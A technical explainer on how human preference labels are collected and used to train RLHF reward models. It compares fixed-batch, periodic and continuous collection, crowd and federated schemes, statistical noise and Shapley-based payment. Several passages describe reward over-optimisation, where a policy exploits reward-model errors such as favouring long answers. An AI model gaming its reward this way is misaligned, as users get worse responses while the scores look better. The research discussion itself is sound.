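# Collecting human preference feedback online to train reward models

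## What a reward model learns, and three ways to collect its data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people like. It starts with a model that has already learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate example responses through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People then compare pairs of the model's responses and pick the better one in each pair. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. During this last stage, researchers call the language model the policy, meaning a rule that takes a prompt and produces a response.

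The people who choose are called raters, and each choice they record is a label. Raters may be paid annotators, crowd workers or ordinary users. Labels are expensive, and they become outdated as training changes the policy, which eventually writes text quite unlike anything the raters saw. Developers therefore have to decide how many labels to collect, and whether to collect them all before training starts or keep collecting them as the policy changes. "Online" feedback usually means the second option, though the word has another sense that causes much confusion.

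### From one choice to a score

A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a rater's choice between them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. In the prompt, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so the latest sources are worth checking. The rater preferred GPT-4's response.

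Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa response a score of 1.4 and the Zuma response 0.4. To turn those scores into a prediction about the rater, developers generally use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference in scores. Writing s(A) and s(B) for the two scores:

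P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[s(A) − s(B)]))

The gap here is 1, so the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73. A gap of 0 would give 0.5, and a gap of 3 would give 0.95.

The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. The rater chose Ramaphosa, so the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. Had the rater chosen Zuma, it would have been −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Training changes the scores to lower the loss, and the strength of the push on them equals the probability that the model gave to the outcome the rater didn't choose. The Ramaphosa label therefore pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.27, while a Zuma label would push them together with a strength of 0.73, nearly three times as hard. A careless wrong click on an easy comparison produces the same kind of strong push. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano,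 Leike and colleagues, 2017) allowed for such errors by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, however far apart the scores are.

Adding 10 to both scores leaves the gap at 1, the probability at 0.73 and the loss at 0.31. Because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, a reward model could add 10 to every score on politics prompts and subtract 3 from every score on poetry prompts, and it would fit the labels equally well. The data therefore determine only the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. A score of 1.4 is neither good nor bad by itself, and a higher score on one prompt than on another is no evidence that the first response is better.

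Developers choose the zero point of a reward model's scores by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shifted its scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Policy training works with any zero point, because adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes neither their order nor the gaps between them. But two versions of a reward model can make identical predictions for every comparison and still produce different scores.

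### Imitating an example, optimising a score

For SFT, the same rater would have written an answer instead of choosing one. Training would then raise the probability of those exact words after that prompt. A bad answer does harm because the model learns to copy it.

Training on written demonstrations has drawbacks, which are a large part of why comparisons caught on. Writing an ideal answer is harder than recognising the better of two. Stiennon and colleagues also point out that the imitation objective doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as an unusual synonym. Meta's researchers explain in *Llama 2* (2023) that they stopped collecting SFT examples for their chat models at 27,540, partly because the model's samples had become competitive with what annotators wrote. They put the effort into comparisons instead and gathered more than 1.4 million.

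The chosen response in a comparison may only be less wrong than its rival, as Nathan Lambert stresses in his online book on RLHF (*Preference Data*), so the comparison doesn't give the model a target to copy. Instead, the label adjusts a reward model, which then scores responses that no rater has seen. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used at most 60,000 human labels for a summarisation policy that trained on 2 million scored responses, more than 30 for every label.

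The label also leaves out the reason for the choice. The PRISM rater may have preferred the Ramaphosa response because it was correct, because it was longer, or because of the cautious note at the end. If correct answers in the data also tend to be long, the reward model will score long responses higher, and the policy will learn to produce them whether or not they are correct. Stiennon and colleagues saw something similar when they asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits. Where the improvement made a summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time.

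Reinforcement learning searches for high scores, so it exploits such errors in the reward model. This leads to over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising after people have stopped liking the responses better. The standard precaution is to penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that of the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues varied the penalty to produce policies that had moved different distances, then asked human labelers to compare their summaries with the reference summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but more made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

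That experiment used live raters, which makes it valuable and also too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised against those, and tracked the true score. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the true score followed the curve

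R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model and its data. The curve climbs, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a different formula, d(α − β log d). More comparisons generally meant a better true score and less over-optimisation, although below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance.

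Buying more labels does not let a developer safely move a policy much further, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The sensible K therefore grows only with the logarithm of M, so each further unit of KL divergence multiplies the number of comparisons needed by a constant factor. The law closely fitted their experiments, in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 labels in place of people.

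The proof assumes that whoever chooses the pairs for comparison has no information about which responses are good. This is true of labels bought in advance, but not of labels on the responses of a policy that has already learned from earlier labels. The logarithm therefore limits only what one batch can support.

### Three collection regimes

In **fixed-batch collection**, developers gather all the labels before training, using responses from one starting policy. In **periodic collection**, they collect labels on the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model, train the policy against it, and repeat. In **continuous collection**, they update the reward model and the policy as each small group of labels arrives. Periodic and continuous collection both aim to keep the labels on-policy, meaning that the compared responses come from the current policy. Lambert notes that people who work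 with preference data use the term more loosely, for responses from the same family of models.

The field began with the continuous version. Christiano and colleagues worked with Atari games and simulated robots, and their raters compared video clips one or two seconds long. The policy acted, people compared clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward model trained on the comparisons so far, all at the same time. To test whether timing mattered, the researchers also ran a version that gathered every label at the start. It did poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same volley went on endlessly. They concluded that human feedback has to be collected throughout training. The labels in that test were synthetic, computed from the game's own score, so it shows the effect of a shifting policy but provides no evidence about how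 raters behave.

Ziegler and colleagues applied continuous collection to language models, using paid raters. Their system retrained the reward model 19 times during a run and paused policy training whenever the labels fell behind schedule. Continuous collection helped on summarisation but made no real difference on simpler style tasks. It was also very hard to operate, because a bug in any one part stopped the whole system and the team often identified poor raters only after training on their labels. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead, and Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping group at OpenAI, did so the following year.

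In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies roughly every week. Their reward models had become unreliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of data there, since the early models rarely wrote anything that good. So they gave crowd workers their best policy, mixed the new comparisons with the old, and used the combined data to train new reward models and policies. Because RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, they gave the crowd workers several policy snapshots at once. The comparisons became harder as the responses improved. The final reward model agreed with the raters on 74% of test comparisons from the earliest models and 67% of those from the latest.

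Llama 2 followed the same pattern on a larger scale, with weekly batches of annotations and five successive RLHF versions. Meta kept collecting new data because, according to *Llama 2*, a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it never trains on the new policy's responses.

### Two meanings of "online"

Stiennon and colleagues alternated between collecting large batches of labels and retraining, and called this the offline setting. Two years later, Bai and colleagues did much the same thing and called it "iterated online RLHF", though they noted that their use of "online" was unconventional because they trained a new model in each round instead of continuing with the old one. Later writers mostly dropped this caveat. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) treats "Iterated-RLHF" and "Online-RLHF" as synonyms, and *RLHF Workflow* (2024) applies "online iterative RLHF" to both the Anthropic and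 the Llama 2 procedures. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses the term more carefully, separating a "batch online" setting from a "sequential online" one, where the policy changes after every comparison.

All of these concern fresh labels. In reinforcement learning, "online" more often refers to fresh responses, which the policy generates at each step and learns from using their scores. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm in RLHF, is online in this sense even when the reward model is frozen and no new labels are being collected.

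| Arrangement | New responses from the policy | New human labels | What researchers call it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against a frozen reward model | At every step | None | "Online" as reinforcement learning; "offline data collection" in Ziegler and colleagues |
| Periodic collection | At every step of policy training | In each round | "Offline" in Stiennon and colleagues; "online" in Bai and colleagues |
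| Continuous collection | At every step | In a stream | "Online" in Ziegler and colleagues |

Scoring fresh responses with a frozen reward model adds no new information about what people want. It only gives the optimizer more chances to find responses that the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues used this setup in their reinforcement learning experiments, and the true score fell even though the responses were fresh.

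Some experiments collect fresh labels from a machine instead of people. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of periodic collection in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round but did not disappear. Fatigue and changes of mind don't affect the model's labels, so the result applies to periodic collection with ideal raters.

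### Human comparisons in 2026

Two cheaper sources of feedback now supplement human labels. In AI feedback, a language model makes the choice that a rater would have made. Automatic checks require no judgement, because a program can test whether a mathematical answer is correct or, in Lambert's example, whether every sentence of a poem about a goldfish begins with the letter g. Liu and colleagues class both as extensions of RLHF. People keep the advantage where their intuitions are, as Bai and colleagues put it in 2022, easy to elicit and hard to formalise. Judging whether a reply is tactful, or useful to the person who asked, still seems to be such a case.

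Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. The available disclosures are mixed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta collected new human preference annotations in each of six rounds, but the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes the same developers as saying that most of their training data was "model-generated".

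Companies that buy human comparisons usually collect them periodically. Lambert describes a typical contract as about six weeks of weekly deliveries, with a small one costing around $500,000. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta also retrains reward models batch by batch for conversational models in production. On later batches of interactive chats that they had not yet been trained on, those reward models scored the preferred response higher only 50 to 55% of the time, close to chance. Accuracy on a batch improved once the developers added it to the training data.

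## Adapting crowd-sourced fine-tuning to reward models

The contracts Lambert describes are for labels from a hired workforce. An alternative is to let anyone contribute and reward people according to how much they improve the model. *Crowd-SFT* (Sotiropoulos, Valapu and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a scheme for supervised fine-tuning. Its only sentence on reward models suggests that the same principles could carry over "by adapting them for reward model training". That adaptation changes almost every part of the scheme.

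### How Crowd-SFT works

In each round, the organisers divide the users into groups, and each group fine-tunes its own copy of the same base model. An evaluation function measures how far each copy's output is from a target, and the closest copy becomes the base model for the next round. Users earn points according to their group's rank. With three groups, each member of the first-place group gets 3 points, each member of the second gets 2, and each member of the third gets 1.

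The researchers first tested the selection step on a language model, without users. GoEmotions is a dataset of Reddit comments that people labelled by emotion, and a classifier trained on it turns any text into 28 numbers, one per emotion. For each emotion, the researchers took the comment with the highest score, found its 100 nearest neighbours and averaged them to get a target. These 100 comments were also the training examples. The baseline was a single model trained on all of them. In the competition, three copies of the model each trained on a third of the examples, and the copy closest to the target won. The researchers then removed the winner's examples from the pool before the next round.

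After three rounds, the competition's distance to the target was 20% smaller than the baseline's for disappointment, 5% smaller for nervousness and 55% smaller for a neutral tone. The baseline had done best on disappointment, worst on nervousness and in between on the neutral tone. The competition also did better than the baseline on the other 25 emotions.

It is hard to say how much of this came from competition. The winning line of models trained three times in succession and the baseline only once, and the experiment had no control that trained three times with a randomly chosen winner. The winning line also saw only about 70 of the 100 examples, and the baseline had stopped improving after 66. Because the researchers chose the winners by the same distance they reported, a lucky sample of comments counts as progress.

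Sotiropoulos and colleagues tested the points in a simulation without a language model. Each user is a list of preferences for film genres, taken from the MovieLens dataset, and the "model" is a list of the same kind. One randomly chosen user plays the expert, whose preferences are the target. Each group moves its copy of the model part of the way towards the average of its members' preferences, with more weight on users who already have more points. The selector picks the copy nearest the target as the winner, but makes a mistake 5% of the time. The main setting had 50 users, 3 groups and 100 rounds.

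The researchers then compared each user's points with an estimate of that user's Shapley value, a measure of individual contribution from game theory (defined below). The two were correlated, but less so as the number of users rose from 10 to 100, under every method of grouping and scoring they used. This makes sense because all members of a group get the same points, and one person's influence is harder to see in a larger group. Randomly reshuffling the groups helped. The settings that tracked contributions best were mostly different from the ones that brought the model closest to the target.

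Both experiments used simulated users rather than live participants. These users are honest and consistent, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues leave careless or hostile ones to future work.

### What changes with a reward model

Crowd-SFT users give the model a target to copy, which comparisons do not provide. The simulated groups could average their members' preferences and move towards the result. Comparisons cannot be averaged this way, so each group would have to train a reward model on its members' choices. In online collection, the policy also generates the responses being compared, so contributors no longer decide what the data cover.

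Disagreement between users also affects reward modeling differently from fine-tuning on written answers. In fine-tuning, a formal answer and a chatty answer to the same prompt are both usable examples. But when two users pick opposite responses in a comparison, their labels push the two scores together, and the reward model can do no better than predict a 0.5 probability that either response is preferred.

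Reward models also need a different target, because nobody can write down the correct score for a response, and the distance between two sets of scores means little when each has an arbitrary zero point. The natural substitute is agreement with held-out labels, measured as the share of comparisons kept out of training in which the reward model scores the rater's preferred response higher. Whoever supplies these labels takes over the role of the expert, so which group wins depends on their preferences.

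Agreement with held-out labels is a weaker guide than distance was, because the purpose of a reward model is to train a good policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicts how well a reward model picks the best of several responses, but results in reinforcement learning also depend on whether the reward model and the policy come from the same base model. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a more accurate reward model can even produce a worse policy in the same amount of training if it scores the policy's responses nearly equally, because the policy then has little to learn from. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the reward model with the worst validation loss in one set avoided over-optimisation, while others with better losses did not. A tournament based on held-out labels would probably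 have eliminated that model.

Crowd-SFT's target also stays put, so a good example remains good. Comparisons become less relevant as the policy changes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that more data from the old policy may not solve this. If the reward model can't match human judgement everywhere, training makes it as accurate as possible on the responses that the policy used to write, at the expense of those it writes now. Their remedy is to reweight the old comparisons. For a comparison between responses a and b, the weight is

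w = [π_new(a) / π_old(a)] × [π_new(b) / π_old(b)]

where π(a) is the probability that a policy writes response a. If the new policy is four times as likely as the old one to write a, and half as likely to write b, the comparison counts double.

With an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplying the labels instead of people, the method raised a small summarisation policy's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%. Most of that gain may not come from the weights. They are ratios that vary enormously over a whole response, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of 10,000 into 1.01. They also made the KL penalty measure distance from the latest policy instead of the starting one. In a separate test with a single run per method, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one reweighted reward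 model and 71.7% with two.

Reweighting also can't replace fresh labels for kinds of response that the old policy never wrote. The theory in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) supports collecting these labels on responses similar to the current policy's, but it gives no rule for how many to collect. The held-out comparisons need refreshing too, because the reward model that performs best on last month's responses may not be the best on this month's.

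### Rival models or one pooled model

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a developer can easily combine everyone's comparisons by adding up the losses and training one reward model on the total. A tournament's winner has to outperform this pooled model, despite being trained on less data. If three groups supply 1,000 comparisons each, the pooled model learns from 3,000 and each competing model from 1,000. Random error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so each competing model's random error is about 1.7 times as large. If the groups share a standard, picking the best of the three models is unlikely to make up for discarding two thirds of the labels.

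The better argument for separate models is that people want different things. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests an extreme case. A language model wrote pairs of responses that differed in style, either elementary against PhD-level or humorous against serious. Forty simulated users formed four equal groups, one for each combination of tastes. A pooled reward model agreed with the users' held-out labels about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Separate models for the four groups agreed 92% of the time.

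Choosing a winner by tournament would not fix the pooled model's problem here. A reward model trained on users who like elementary, humorous answers would predict those users' preferences well, get the preferences of users with the opposite tastes wrong, and be right about half the time for everyone else. Its average accuracy over all users would be about 50%. Every competing model would have about the same average, so the winner would be determined by chance.

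A developer can instead keep every group's model and combine their judgements. The best-known such scheme comes from federated learning, in which training data stay on users' devices and only model updates go to a central server. In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced the reward model with a selector, a network that reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. In the simple version, FedBis, the server sends one selector to a few users at a time, each user trains it on their own comparisons, and the server averages the results.

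In the extended version, FedBiscuit, the server keeps three or five selectors. Periodically, each user tests every selector on some of the user's own comparisons and reports the losses. The server assigns users to the selector that fits them best, moving some to their next-best selector to keep the groups equal in size. At the end, the selectors vote on pairs of new responses from the language model, and the majority choices become its training data. The vote uses every group's work, whereas a tournament can discard some of it. Wu and colleagues also expected several selectors to be harder to fool than one.

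Their results only modestly support the grouping. For summarisation, they used comparisons that human workers had already made for Stiennon and colleagues' research, and had another model judge the final summaries. FedBis did better than FedBiscuit with two of the three networks they tried as selectors. Wu and colleagues explain that the workers had met regularly to agree on standards, which left little disagreement for the groups to capture. For question answering, where the labels came from the number of likes on Reddit answers, FedBiscuit had the best result with one language model (a 5.6% win rate against GPT-4, compared with 5.3% for FedBis) and FedBis had the best result with the other (4.6%, compared with 4.1% for FedBiscuit). These differences are hardly larger than the margins of error.

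Kim and colleagues doubt that groups need separate models. They also trained a single reward model by federated averaging, and on the four conflicting groups it too began at 50% agreement. After 10 more training steps on one user's labels, it agreed with that user 93% of the time on average, compared with only 52% for the pooled model. They argue that every user's copy learns to detect traits such as humour, whether or not the user likes them. Averaging the copies preserves this ability but cancels the opposing preferences, which a few labels can then restore. The effect was weaker when some groups were three times the size of others, but sampling users evenly across the groups brought it back.

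Disagreement among real annotators is milder. One test used labels from 34 people who compared summaries. After further training on each annotator's own labels, the pooled model reached 61.0%, the FedBiscuit-style groups 57.1%, the averaged model 63.0% and its balanced-sampling version 64.4%. With only 50 test comparisons per annotator, or 1,700 in all, the gap between the averaged model and its balanced-sampling version could easily be due to chance.

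A personal assistant can use a personal reward model, but a policy that serves everyone needs one score for each response. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF*, compared ways to combine scores from different groups. Suppose two groups score response X at 2.0 and −0.5, and response Y at 0.6 and 0.4. Averaging favours X, at 0.75 to 0.5. Taking the lowest score for each response favours Y, at 0.4 to −0.5. Srewa and colleagues proposed a compromise, an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups the policy has served badly so far. In their experiments, models predicted how people in different countries would answer survey questions, and the adaptive rule gave the most even results across countries while keeping average performance competitive. *APPA* (2026) develops a similar rule.

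These rules are harder to apply to Bradley–Terry reward models, whose scores have no fixed zero point. Raising all of one group's scores for a prompt by 10 doesn't change the ranking by average, but it can make the other group's score the lowest for every response. The first group then has no influence under the lowest-score rule. The scale also matters, because the average in the example would have favoured Y if the second group's model had produced gaps three times as wide. In *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), each participant subtracts the mean of its scores and divides by their standard deviation before sending them to the server. This makes the scales comparable, but a group with mild preferences then counts as much as a group with strong ones.

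### Small leads between rival models

Suppose a developer runs a tournament, and one reward model agrees with 700 of 1,000 held-out labels. The standard error, or typical size of the random error in that 70%, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. Another 1,000 comparisons of the same kind could easily have given 69% or 71%.

The standard error of a lead is larger than the error in either score, because both scores are uncertain. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates it for two separately tested models as the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is about 2.0 points here. By the usual convention, a lead should be at least about twice its standard error, so a lead under four points is unconvincing.

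*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends testing both models on the same comparisons. This reduces the standard error of the lead, because only the comparisons that exactly one model gets right affect the lead. Suppose the models score 71% and 69% on 1,000 comparisons, with only the leader right on 60 and only its rival right on 40. The standard error of the lead falls to 1.0 point, so a two-point lead is just statistically significant. At the same rate of disagreement, a one-point lead would need about 3,800 comparisons.

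Choosing the top scorer from several reward models biases its score upward. If three models are all truly 70% accurate and each is tested on its own 1,000 comparisons, the best of the three scores will average about 71.2%. With ten such models, it will average about 72.2%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this effect on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of responses, where companies could test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best. A reward-model tournament also selects the top scorer in every round. To get a fair estimate of the winner's accuracy, the developer has to test it on comparisons that weren't used to choose it.

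When points depend on rank, this noise affects how much users are paid. If three groups are equally good, a user's points in each round are a random draw from 1, 2 and 3. Over the 100 rounds of the Crowd-SFT simulation, most of the luck averages out, and a user finishes with about 200 points, with a standard deviation of 8. Over six rounds, as Meta ran for Llama 3, the average is 12 and the standard deviation is 2. One user could easily finish with 14 points and another with 10 for equally useful labels.

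### Sharing the credit

Pay could depend on how much the labels improve the reward model instead of on rank. The difficulty is that the value of one person's labels depends on what everyone else has supplied. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, brought a solution from game theory to this problem. Imagine that the contributors arrive one at a time, and credit each with the improvement at the moment of arrival. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order of arrival. As a formula, for contributor i among a set N of n contributors,

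φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that excludes i, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the performance of a model trained on that group's data. The factorials count the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Take three contributors to a reward model. With no data, its accuracy is 50%. With labels from A or B it is 60%, and with both it is still 60%, because their labels are duplicates. With C alone it is 54%. With C and either or both of the others, it is 66%. The gains, in percentage points, are:

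| Order of arrival | A's gain | B's gain | C's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

The three values add up to 16, the whole improvement from 50% to 66%. A and B split the credit for the same information, which lowers each of them to the level of C, whose labels are much weaker alone but impossible to replace. Without B, A's value would have been 11 and C's would have been 5. B therefore gets 5.33 for copying A's labels, which adds nothing. A loses 5.67, of which 5.33 goes to B and the remaining 0.33 to C.

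Calculating these values requires training a model for every possible group of contributors, which means 2ⁿ − 1 models for n contributors, or about a million billion for 50. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) presents a shortcut for methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. If the policy is trained on one data source after another and reaches the ideal result each time, the sources' effects on its log-probabilities add up. A developer can then train one model per source and use these to calculate the effect of any combination. With nine sources, this took 9 training runs instead of 511. Real training falls short of the ideal, but the errors were at most twice the variation between repeated training runs. The values also depended somewhat on which reward model scored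 the results.

The shortcut doesn't transfer directly to a pooled reward model, because adding up the effects counts duplicated labels twice. In the example, A and B together would outweigh C by more than they should, even though a reward model trained on the pooled labels learns nothing new from the second copy.

### Paying people as they arrive

Paying contributors is harder when collection is online, because they expect payment before anyone knows who else will contribute. The obvious rule is to pay each person for the gain their labels add when they arrive. If the order is A, B, C, the payments are 10, 0 and 6. B gets nothing for supplying the same labels as A because B arrived second.

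The same rule can reward waiting. C earns 4 by contributing first but 6 by waiting until A has contributed, because C's labels are worth more in combination with A's. *Participation Incentives in Online Cooperative Games* (Aziz, Guo and Sun, 2025) discusses the condition that rules this out, which is that the gains have to be submodular, meaning that a contribution never becomes more valuable when others have contributed more. Complementary labels violate this condition, though duplicates satisfy it. Delay is especially harmful when training a reward model because the policy keeps changing while people hold back their labels.

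Recalculating the Shapley values after each arrival removes the advantage of waiting, but the organisers would have to take back money they had already paid. A, for example, is owed 10 at first, 5 once B has arrived and 5.33 once C has. Earlier research on these games proved that no rule can always meet three conditions at once: matching the Shapley values on average, never reducing anyone's total and never rewarding delay.

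Aziz and colleagues drop the requirement to match Shapley values and look for rules that keep the other two properties. The simplest rule divides each gain equally among everyone present. A gets 10 points on arriving, B's arrival adds nothing, and C's arrival adds 6 points, which are split equally among the three, for totals of 12, 2 and 2. Nobody benefits from waiting and no one's total falls, but the rule also rewards people whose labels are worthless in any combination. Excluding those people exactly can require testing an exponential number of combinations, but Aziz and colleagues also found weighted rules that exclude them with only on the order of n² tests.

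For a reward model, each test requires training on one combination of labels and measuring the accuracy, so 50 contributors would require something like 2,500 training runs. The theory also assumes that every test measures accuracy exactly. If 50 people together raise accuracy by 16 points, the average contribution is about 0.3 points, far below the 1.4-point standard error of a test on 1,000 comparisons. Measured gains are therefore workable for paying a few large groups or data suppliers, but pay for individual raters has to depend on the quality of their labels.

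## Deciding how often to collect labels and update

A developer has to decide how many labels to collect between updates. The interval can be a few minutes, a week or the whole project. Short intervals keep the responses being compared close to what the policy currently produces, but they leave little time to check labels and require raters to be at work whenever the policy is training.

### A four-way comparison with simulated raters

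The main test of this choice is *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), which compared fixed-batch, periodic and continuous collection, along with a continuous version that also chooses informative responses to compare. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already gone through SFT. The experiments used 200,000 training prompts on topics such as writing, coding and science, and handled comparisons in groups of 64.

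A simulator supplied all the labels in place of people. It was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, and trained on real human feedback. The simulator scored both responses, and the Bradley–Terry formula converted the difference in scores into a probability. A random draw with that probability decided the label, so the lower-scoring response sometimes won. The same simulator evaluated the trained policies by comparing their responses with the starting model's on 1,000 prompts outside the training set. The win rate is the average probability that it preferred the trained policy's response. The results therefore show how efficiently each procedure learns this simulator's preferences, but they don't show whether people would like the responses.

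For fixed-batch collection, Asghari and colleagues trained one reward model and then one policy against it. They saved a copy of the policy every 160 steps and kept the copy with the best win rate on a separate set of prompts.

For periodic collection, they did the same with the first 400 groups, or 25,600 labels, then used the resulting policy to generate the responses for the next 400. After each round, they retrained the reward model and the policy from their initial parameters, using all the labels collected so far. Using 200,000 labels this way takes about eight rounds.

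In continuous collection, neither network starts again. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, and the simulator compares two of the 16, picked at random.
2. The reward model takes one training step on the 64 new labels.
3. The policy takes one training step on the same prompts. It learns from the two responses that the simulator compared, and from the two that the updated reward model scores highest and lowest.
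4. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 other prompts and takes another step, using only the reward model's scores.

The full method replaces the random pick in step 1 with the pair whose outcome the reward model is least certain about.

### Why continuous training collapsed

Without a further change, continuous training worked for a while and then the win rate fell sharply. Asghari and colleagues describe this as the usual fate of earlier continuous algorithms. Their remedy is a small positive constant, ε, in the policy's update. For a pair of responses A and B, the change in the policy's parameters is

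Δθ = [P(A preferred to B) − 1/2 + ε] ∇ log π(A) − β ∇KL

Here P is the reward model's prediction, π(A) is the probability that the policy writes A, and ∇ is the direction of parameter change that increases a quantity fastest. The last term, weighted by β, keeps the policy close to a running average of its recent versions.

If ε = 0 and the reward model gives A an 80% chance of winning, the bracket is 0.3, so the update makes A more likely. The procedure also uses each pair in reverse order, which gives B a bracket of −0.3 and makes it less likely with equal strength. With ε = 0.05, the brackets become 0.35 and −0.25, so the update raises A more strongly than it lowers B.

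Asghari and colleagues do not explain why such a small change works. One plausible reason is that making a response less likely has to make something else more likely, possibly text that the policy has never produced. The constant slightly pushes up the probability of every response in the training pairs, good or bad. If these were ordinary random samples from the policy, that push would average out to zero. But each token (a word or part of a word) was sampled from only the policy's five most likely options, so the push favours likely tokens over the many unlikely ones that make text incoherent.

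Two simpler remedies, going back to a copy of the policy from before the collapse and lowering the learning rate to delay it, gave lower win rates than the constant did. The researchers also tried training the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model. The best version they found did somewhat better than fixed-batch collection but much worse than continuous collection with a reward model.

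### How large the gain is, and where it comes from

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched the win rate that fixed-batch collection reached with 200,000. This reduction of more than tenfold comes from continuous updating and the choice of comparisons together, and Asghari and colleagues do not quantify the contribution of either. They report that all three alternatives did much better than fixed-batch collection, especially the full method, and conclude that continuous learning and uncertainty-based selection "each offer enormous gains". A developer who adopts only continuous updating should expect less than a tenfold reduction, but how much less is not yet known.

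The gap between fixed-batch and continuous collection reflects more than timing. The continuous procedure trains the policy on the best and worst of 16 responses, while the fixed-batch procedure uses two random ones. The researchers also tuned each of the four procedures separately by trial and error, so more than one thing changed between them. Periodic collection differs from fixed-batch collection in little besides the source of the responses, so its advantage is the cleaner evidence for using fresh responses.

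The paper's most striking figure, a 1,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the win rates of the full method and another to those of fixed-batch collection, both of the form

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the win rate would be 50%, and b controls how fast the remaining losses shrink. Extending both curves, they predict that the full method with 1 million labels would match fixed-batch collection with 1 billion. The fixed-batch curve then reaches 5,000 times beyond the largest run.

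The prediction is also very sensitive to b. For 20,000 labels to match 200,000 and 1 million to match 1 billion, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the full method as for fixed-batch collection. If the ratio were 1.8, 1 million labels would match only about 230 million. The tenfold saving at 20,000 labels was measured, so it is the figure to use for planning.

### Why fresh responses help

Suppose people prefer answers that cite a source, but the starting policy cites one in only 1% of its responses. In about 98% of comparisons, neither response has a citation, so the label contains no information about citations. Only about 200 of every 10,000 comparisons are between a response with a citation and one without. Once the policy cites sources in 30% of its responses, that number rises to about 4,200.

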